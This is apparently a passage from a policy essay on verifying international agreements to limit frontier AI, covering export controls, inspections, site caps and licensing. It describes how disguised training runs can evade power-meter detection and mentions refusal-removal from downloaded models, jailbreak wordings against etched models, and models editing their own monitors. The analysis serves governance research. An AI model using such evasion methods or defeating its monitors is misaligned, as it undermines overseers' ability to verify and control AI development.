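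The test can mislead drafters who apply it to every layer at once. Suppose two layers each catch 60% of the same violations, independently of each other, so that together they catch 84%. Each looks unnecessary while the other is in place, and a careless drafter might remove both. It is safer to remove one layer, then run the test again on what remains. Whistleblower protection may be worth keeping because it costs little and inspectors will miss some violations.

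The MIRI draft's control on ordinary chips does badly on this test. It might stop a non-member from building a cluster out of ordinary processors, but training a large model on such a cluster would be slow and expensive. The control also isn't needed to stop sellers from passing off AI chips as ordinary ones, because inspectors can tell them apart.

### A simple agreement now or a full one later

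Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path to their full draft in six stages, because they don't expect governments to adopt it all at once. In the first, the United States and China promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of training runs above an agreed size. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods. The draft's ban on large training runs takes effect only in the fourth. The last two stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

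The stages have no dates. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have not agreed to notify each other of training runs. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who expects substance "only after mutual trust is built".

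Lifland would start with the audited reports on compute use described earlier, because most later layers need them. The reports don't restrict anything by themselves, but they let a company prove that it is keeping a promise. For example, a rule might keep a new model out of internal use for some months. To check this, auditors would have to distinguish internal work from customers' work and make sure that the company wasn't getting the same research done through its own public service or a competitor's. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

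California's SB 53 applies the disclosure-first approach domestically. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore makes companies publish evidence that can inform later rules. Such laws could spread without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests copying the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards for countries to adopt in their own laws. The paper considers this model suitable for customer checks at cloud companies.

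Two rival governments could also begin with a few narrow claims that each can check. The work of Shih and colleagues would support this approach. Amodo gives the example of a claim that certain chips are only running models, not training them. Each government could let the other test that claim at one named data centre. A trial like this would help develop the tools that larger agreements need. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes one scheme that would need special verification hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides had verified and could use for private computations. The Initiative expects early research to reduce the costs and security concerns.

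An agreement with few terms can still be hard to reach. In the bargain discussed earlier, each side declares its large runs and lets the other monitor them. To agree to this, according to War on the Rocks, both governments would need to doubt that a small lead would last and think that an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth.

### Whether a partial agreement is worse than none

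A partial agreement can do harm by moving competition to whatever it leaves out. Lifland's example is the rule discussed earlier that delays training runs but does not restrict research. He calls the resulting stock of unused methods a "software overhang" and warns that other countries could steal these methods before the runs were allowed. The public might also believe that governments had dealt with the problem.

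Delay also makes a later agreement harder. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that registering chips in stages may give states more opportunities to hide them. If, in the meantime, someone trains a model that can automate much of AI research, the parties will also need the controls on inference discussed earlier, which are more invasive.

One argument for a partial agreement is that the alternative is usually no agreement, which would leave both training runs and research unrestricted. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. The first treaty did not prevent the second, but the two countries kept testing underground during the eleven years between them, and there may not be that much time to fill the gaps in an AI agreement.

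Preparation can shorten the gap. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what AI treaties can learn from nuclear ones, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority and precedents that would let governments complete it quickly once they had the political will. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development is worth the downsides, but they say their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible without preparation now. They want early measures to have few drawbacks if the danger never appears, and to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

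Verified disclosure meets both conditions fairly well if all the leading companies have to take part. The software overhang is a strong objection to partial limits but not to disclosure, which doesn't limit development. Disclosure is still somewhat risky because a company that learns it is only weeks behind a rival may speed up.

If governments start with a partial limit, they should set a date for adding the missing layers. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, which is too slow because if training efficiency improves 10x a year, it will improve a thousandfold between meetings. A limit that expired after a year would put more pressure on negotiators, but companies could prepare to race as soon as it lapsed. An expiry date is therefore safer for a disclosure agreement than for a cap.

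## When the object that serves one aim harms another

A layer that catches every violation it targets can still harm another of the agreement's aims. Drafters face six such conflicts, and the available remedies range from fairly good to poor.

### Denying chips to a country that has to sign

Export controls hold China back by keeping its chips scarce. An agreement to limit the AI race needs China to join, declare its chips and allow inspections. The controls make that harder because they give Beijing a reason to see any limit as another attempt to hold it back, and because they push China to build a chip supply that other members can't track through Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research lab, describes China's response as a bet on cheap power, domestic chips and open models that need less compute.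 That bet looks better now than it did a few years ago because much of the demand for compute has moved from training models to running them.

The American rule on rented chips came out on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. People briefed on the preparations said the two sides had still planned AI talks around the summit, on safeguards against misuse. That claim comes from HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China*, a weak source because it is a repost of a news report.

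The rule didn't end the talks. Nobody can tell from one meeting whether Beijing would have offered more without it, though China hadn't agreed to any limits in September either.

Hopes for a deal with China may also have weakened export controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible export violations, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

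The best remedy is to offer China access to chips in return for inspections. Supporters of chip controls argue that China will negotiate only if it has something to gain, and access to chips is what Washington can offer. For example, Chinese companies could rent more than the rule's threshold at any site that admits inspectors from both countries. The US government is already set up to make such a trade. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, and the treasury secretary also leads the AI talks with Beijing. The rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

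That discretion also makes the offer less believable. Washington eased chip sales to China in January and tightened rentals in November, so Beijing has little reason to expect a concession to last. The trade can work if a treaty fixes its terms, but not if Washington wants to keep its lead for good.

### Inspectors as a route for theft

To check that a developer has paused, inspectors may want its code, its logs and saved copies of its models, which a thief would also want. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft agreement.

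The fear that inspectors will spy has a basis. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American intelligence agents had worked under cover on United Nations weapons inspection teams in Iraq. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could slow frontier AI, cites a 1987 precedent, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to admit one another's inspectors to missile sites. The terms of that agreement matter more to a drafter than the fact that it was reached. At the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, American inspectors worked at the factory gate and could X-ray certain containers as they left, but they had no right to walk the assembly floor.

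Metering a data centre's power supply comes close to a gate inspection, because it doesn't require touching the chips or reading any code. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter can find a training run hidden among declared inference. In standard training, the chips work through each step together and then share results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A detector that looks for this rhythm caught most of the disguised runs within a day. The best disguise tested escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. With that disguise, 1,000 H100s would need about 224 days instead of 116 for a 10^25 FLOP run.

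The meter can miss some training. Varying the amount of real work in each step weakens the detector. The practice attempts in reinforcement learning are inference, so they presumably would not show the rhythm either. A state would also put more effort into evasion than a research team can.

Still, the remedy works fairly well for checking one claim, that a site is not doing large-scale training. It does not help with rules that depend on what the code contains, such as the MIRI draft's list of approved training methods or a ban on models editing their own monitors. To check these, inspectors have to read some of the code. The parties can require inspectors to work on computers that never leave the building, and can release only the result of each check. These limits protect the weights much better than the training methods, because an inspector can remember a method.

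### What the chips do after a training cap

A cap on training leaves a company with chips it has already paid for. Lifland and colleagues see two main uses for them, selling more inference and doing safety research. Companies have a financial incentive to choose sales. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. According to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), analysts expect customers to notice little, since existing models would still serve them. In Dean and Larsen's example company, the share of chips serving customers rises from about a fifth to about half.

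When customers have more chips, they can run models more cheaply and for longer, which creates more chances for misuse. A lower price changes little for a single attempted break-in, which is already cheap, but it matters more for crimes that people repeat millions of times, such as sending fraudulent messages or automatically searching for vulnerable computers. According to Ord, though, open weights become somewhat less important if good answers come to depend on large amounts of inference, because someone with a copy of the weights but few chips can't get the best out of them.

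Over time, a cap that spreads existing models through workplaces could also make the next restriction harder to pass. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that could leave governments without the option of restraint, and rates it as difficult to reverse.

The hardwired pause deals with part of this problem. If chips ran only approved models, as Holliday proposed in Nautilus, a criminal couldn't use them to run a downloaded model whose refusals somebody had trained away, but an ordinary cap wouldn't prevent this.

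However, the design raises three problems of its own:

- The older chips can run anything. If owners sell them off cheaply as the new ones arrive, small groups will be able to afford more of them, so "phased out" has to mean destroyed or kept in monitored sites.
- A model etched into silicon keeps its weaknesses. Attackers would have up to ten years to look for a wording that defeats its refusals, and the developer couldn't retrain it. The adapter memory on a chip like Taalas's could hold a repair, but an attacker with the chip could load an adapter that removes the refusals.
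- If companies sell the chips outright, the developer can't log requests or close accounts.

The remedy for the last two is to keep the chips in declared data centres and sell only access, with filters that run separately and can be changed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already document ways to slow, suspend or withdraw a service, but *Beyond Training* finds that each has only part of what a full shutdown procedure would need. Hosting would probably contain misuse about as well as today's closed services do. It can't make a flawed approved model safe, so the approval test has to be stricter than the test for an ordinary release.

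### Chips gathered in a few sites

Inspectors prefer a few large sites to thousands of small ones, but the same arrangement would suit anyone who wanted to seize or destroy a country's computing power. The MIRI draft would let its coalition disrupt forbidden projects if necessary, so the register of declared sites could also be used as a list of targets.

Iran shows the risk that inspection could give an attacker useful information. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow, two enrichment sites that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency soon afterwards. Inspection had not given the locations away, since foreign intelligence knew of Fordow before any inspector went there. Satellites can likewise already find large data centres. But the agency's reports did describe what each site held.

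Concentration of power at home is the harder half of the problem. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres already hold the vast majority of AI computing power, so gathering chips changes little for the biggest owners. It changes more for universities and start-ups, whose computers a government could then cut off with a single order. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens some pathways to authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is riskier, a judgement they don't support with an estimate.

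The best remedy uses the idea of breakout time. A treaty could limit the size of each site so that anyone who seized one would still need months to complete a forbidden training run. If the treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, a site limited to about 13,000 H100-equivalents would take about 90 days to reach the cap. A country with a million H100-equivalents would need about 77 such sites. Two resident inspectors at each would require 154 people, which is affordable.

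This works against a company, a terrorist group or a general who seizes one building, but not against the government itself. If a government seized ten sites and linked them, the 90 days would shrink to about nine. Iran's nuclear deal handled the equivalent risk by sending most of the enriched uranium abroad, but neither the United States nor China is likely to store its best chips in another country. Only a smaller total stock of chips would give more warning against a host government.

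### The reward for using less compute

When an agreement caps the FLOP a developer may use, the surest way to get ahead is to find more efficient algorithms. These algorithms then spread to people the cap was meant to stop, and unlike chips, they can't be taken back. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Small groups gain the most from improvements in training efficiency. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, then after two years a run of 10^22 FLOP can match one that took 10^24 when the cap began. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, could complete the smaller run in about a week.

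A cap would give developers more reason to look for better methods, though it is less certain that it would speed this research up. Chinese developers short of chips put great effort into efficient models, which fits the theory that it would. But American companies with plenty of chips also made large gains, and the value of some improvements only becomes clear in experiments that a cap would forbid.

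Banning the research is the direct remedy, but a ban is nearly impossible to verify. Keeping the methods secret would keep them from non-parties but make rivals more suspicious of each other. A limit on measured ability would reduce the incentive to do the research, since a better method would no longer allow a stronger model, only a cheaper one. However, today's tests are too weak to enforce that limit on their own.

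The best available option is probably a limit on the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research, of the kind Dean and Larsen describe. It restricts the experiments that produce new methods without requiring auditors to decide which ideas are dangerous. It would slow the leak for a year or two, but it would not help against a method that somebody discovers on a few chips and posts online.

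### Licences and the companies that hold them

A government can supervise five licensed developers far more closely than five hundred, but the licence may also protect those five from competition. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the L.A. Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it, and so to "prevent competition". Drafters should plan for that possibility, though his suspicion doesn't show that the companies' warnings about AI are insincere. Heavy regulatory duties tend to favour companies that already have lawyers. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut back on outside technology suppliers, and Google's share of what remained grew.

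A hardwired pause would make the problem worse because the owners of approved models would face no new competitors, as Fithian and his co-authors acknowledge in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. An agreement between competing companies to slow down has a similar problem. It may break competition law, and exempting it would legalize something that normally harms customers.

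Safety research can suffer too, because it competes with customers and capabilities work for the same chips, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains. Outside researchers depend on the licence holders for both computing time and models to study. Before large language models, people who worried about AI systems going wrong had little to experiment on, and a university that can't train or look inside a strong model would be in much the same position.

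The remedies here are better. A minimum share for safety research, such as the 25% that Lifland and colleagues suggest, would protect it from commercial demands, and auditors can check it from the same logs as the capabilities limit. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices and company laptops, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. A treaty could extend the same access to academic researchers. These measures would probably preserve safety research, but they would do less about monopoly. Governments could open licences to any company that meets the standard, but during a pause a newcomer could not lawfully train a rival model, so governments would have to regulate prices.

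### Order and exemptions

The parties can reduce some conflicts by taking steps in the right order. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, so the parties should count existing chips before announcing a cap. Developers should secure their weights before inspectors arrive, and makers of inference-only chips should reach volume production before owners have to give up older chips.

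Lifland and colleagues want domestic limits to become international as early as possible. How long each stage can last depends on who could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause could last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause could last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. A country could therefore start alone and put off the conflict over chip denial, but only for months.

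Exemptions depend on being able to tell who is exempt. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone because of a restriction based on nationality, since it could not separate users that way. This took a defensive tool away from the people protecting networks. Any agreement that treats users differently by country should require working identity checks before its restrictions apply, because without them a rule against proliferation can end up helping criminals.

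### Separate agreements for separate aims

States could also avoid some conflicts by negotiating each aim separately, with different members. Amodei's September essay hints at this approach. He describes a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses as the most feasible agreement. Joint testing of models before release would be more difficult, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still, according to The Times of Israel. The table adds chip denial, which already exists, and shows where the four measures would conflict.

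| Agreement | Main aim | Members it needs | Conflict with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons | Prevent misuse | As many states as possible | Very little |
| Shared tests before release | Prevent misuse and loss of control | Every state with a frontier developer | Testers see rivals' models |
| Speed limit on self-improving AI | Slow the race, prevent loss of control | The United States and China | Needs inspection of chips that export controls deny to China |
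| Denial of chips and equipment | Keep capability from non-parties | States in the chip supply chain | Gives China a reason to refuse the speed limit |

Diplomats are already working on separate tracks. Ng quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, who thinks the US and China may start with something easier, like farm trade, to build trust. IFP wants the US-China dialogue to prepare joint guidelines and verification measures while export policy proceeds separately.

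Nuclear diplomacy separated its aims in much the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with the spread of weapons, a group of supplier states controls exports, and Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own arsenals. But the separation was never complete, because the treaty also commits its members to pursue disarmament. States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers ignore this commitment. Members of an AI agreement would probably also link what they gave up to what the leading states kept.

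Separate agreements help most when they regulate different objects. A ban on biological weapons work doesn't depend on chip sales, so it can survive a dispute over export controls. A speed limit on AI development and a chip embargo both depend on China's computing power, even if they are in separate agreements.

### Where drafters have to choose

No drafting can remove the choice between keeping a lead over China and stopping the race with it. An embargo can be a bargaining tool or a permanent barrier, but China has little reason to accept inspections if the embargo is permanent. Amodei tries to do both. His plan includes strict limits on chip exports and eventual global agreements, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little. That may be true of a mild limit,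 which leaves the leader ahead, but it can't be true of a long pause, which lets the follower catch up. Hsiao reports that Amodei also concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach. Scher and colleagues openly choose to stop the race, and they list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement.

Drafters must also decide whether rivals should see each other's research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan models, research becomes transparent so that neither side fears a secret breakthrough. But if non-parties can also see this research, they gain efficient methods that let a small cluster do the work of a large one. The parties could share results only with each other, but each would then have to trust the other's security as much as its own.
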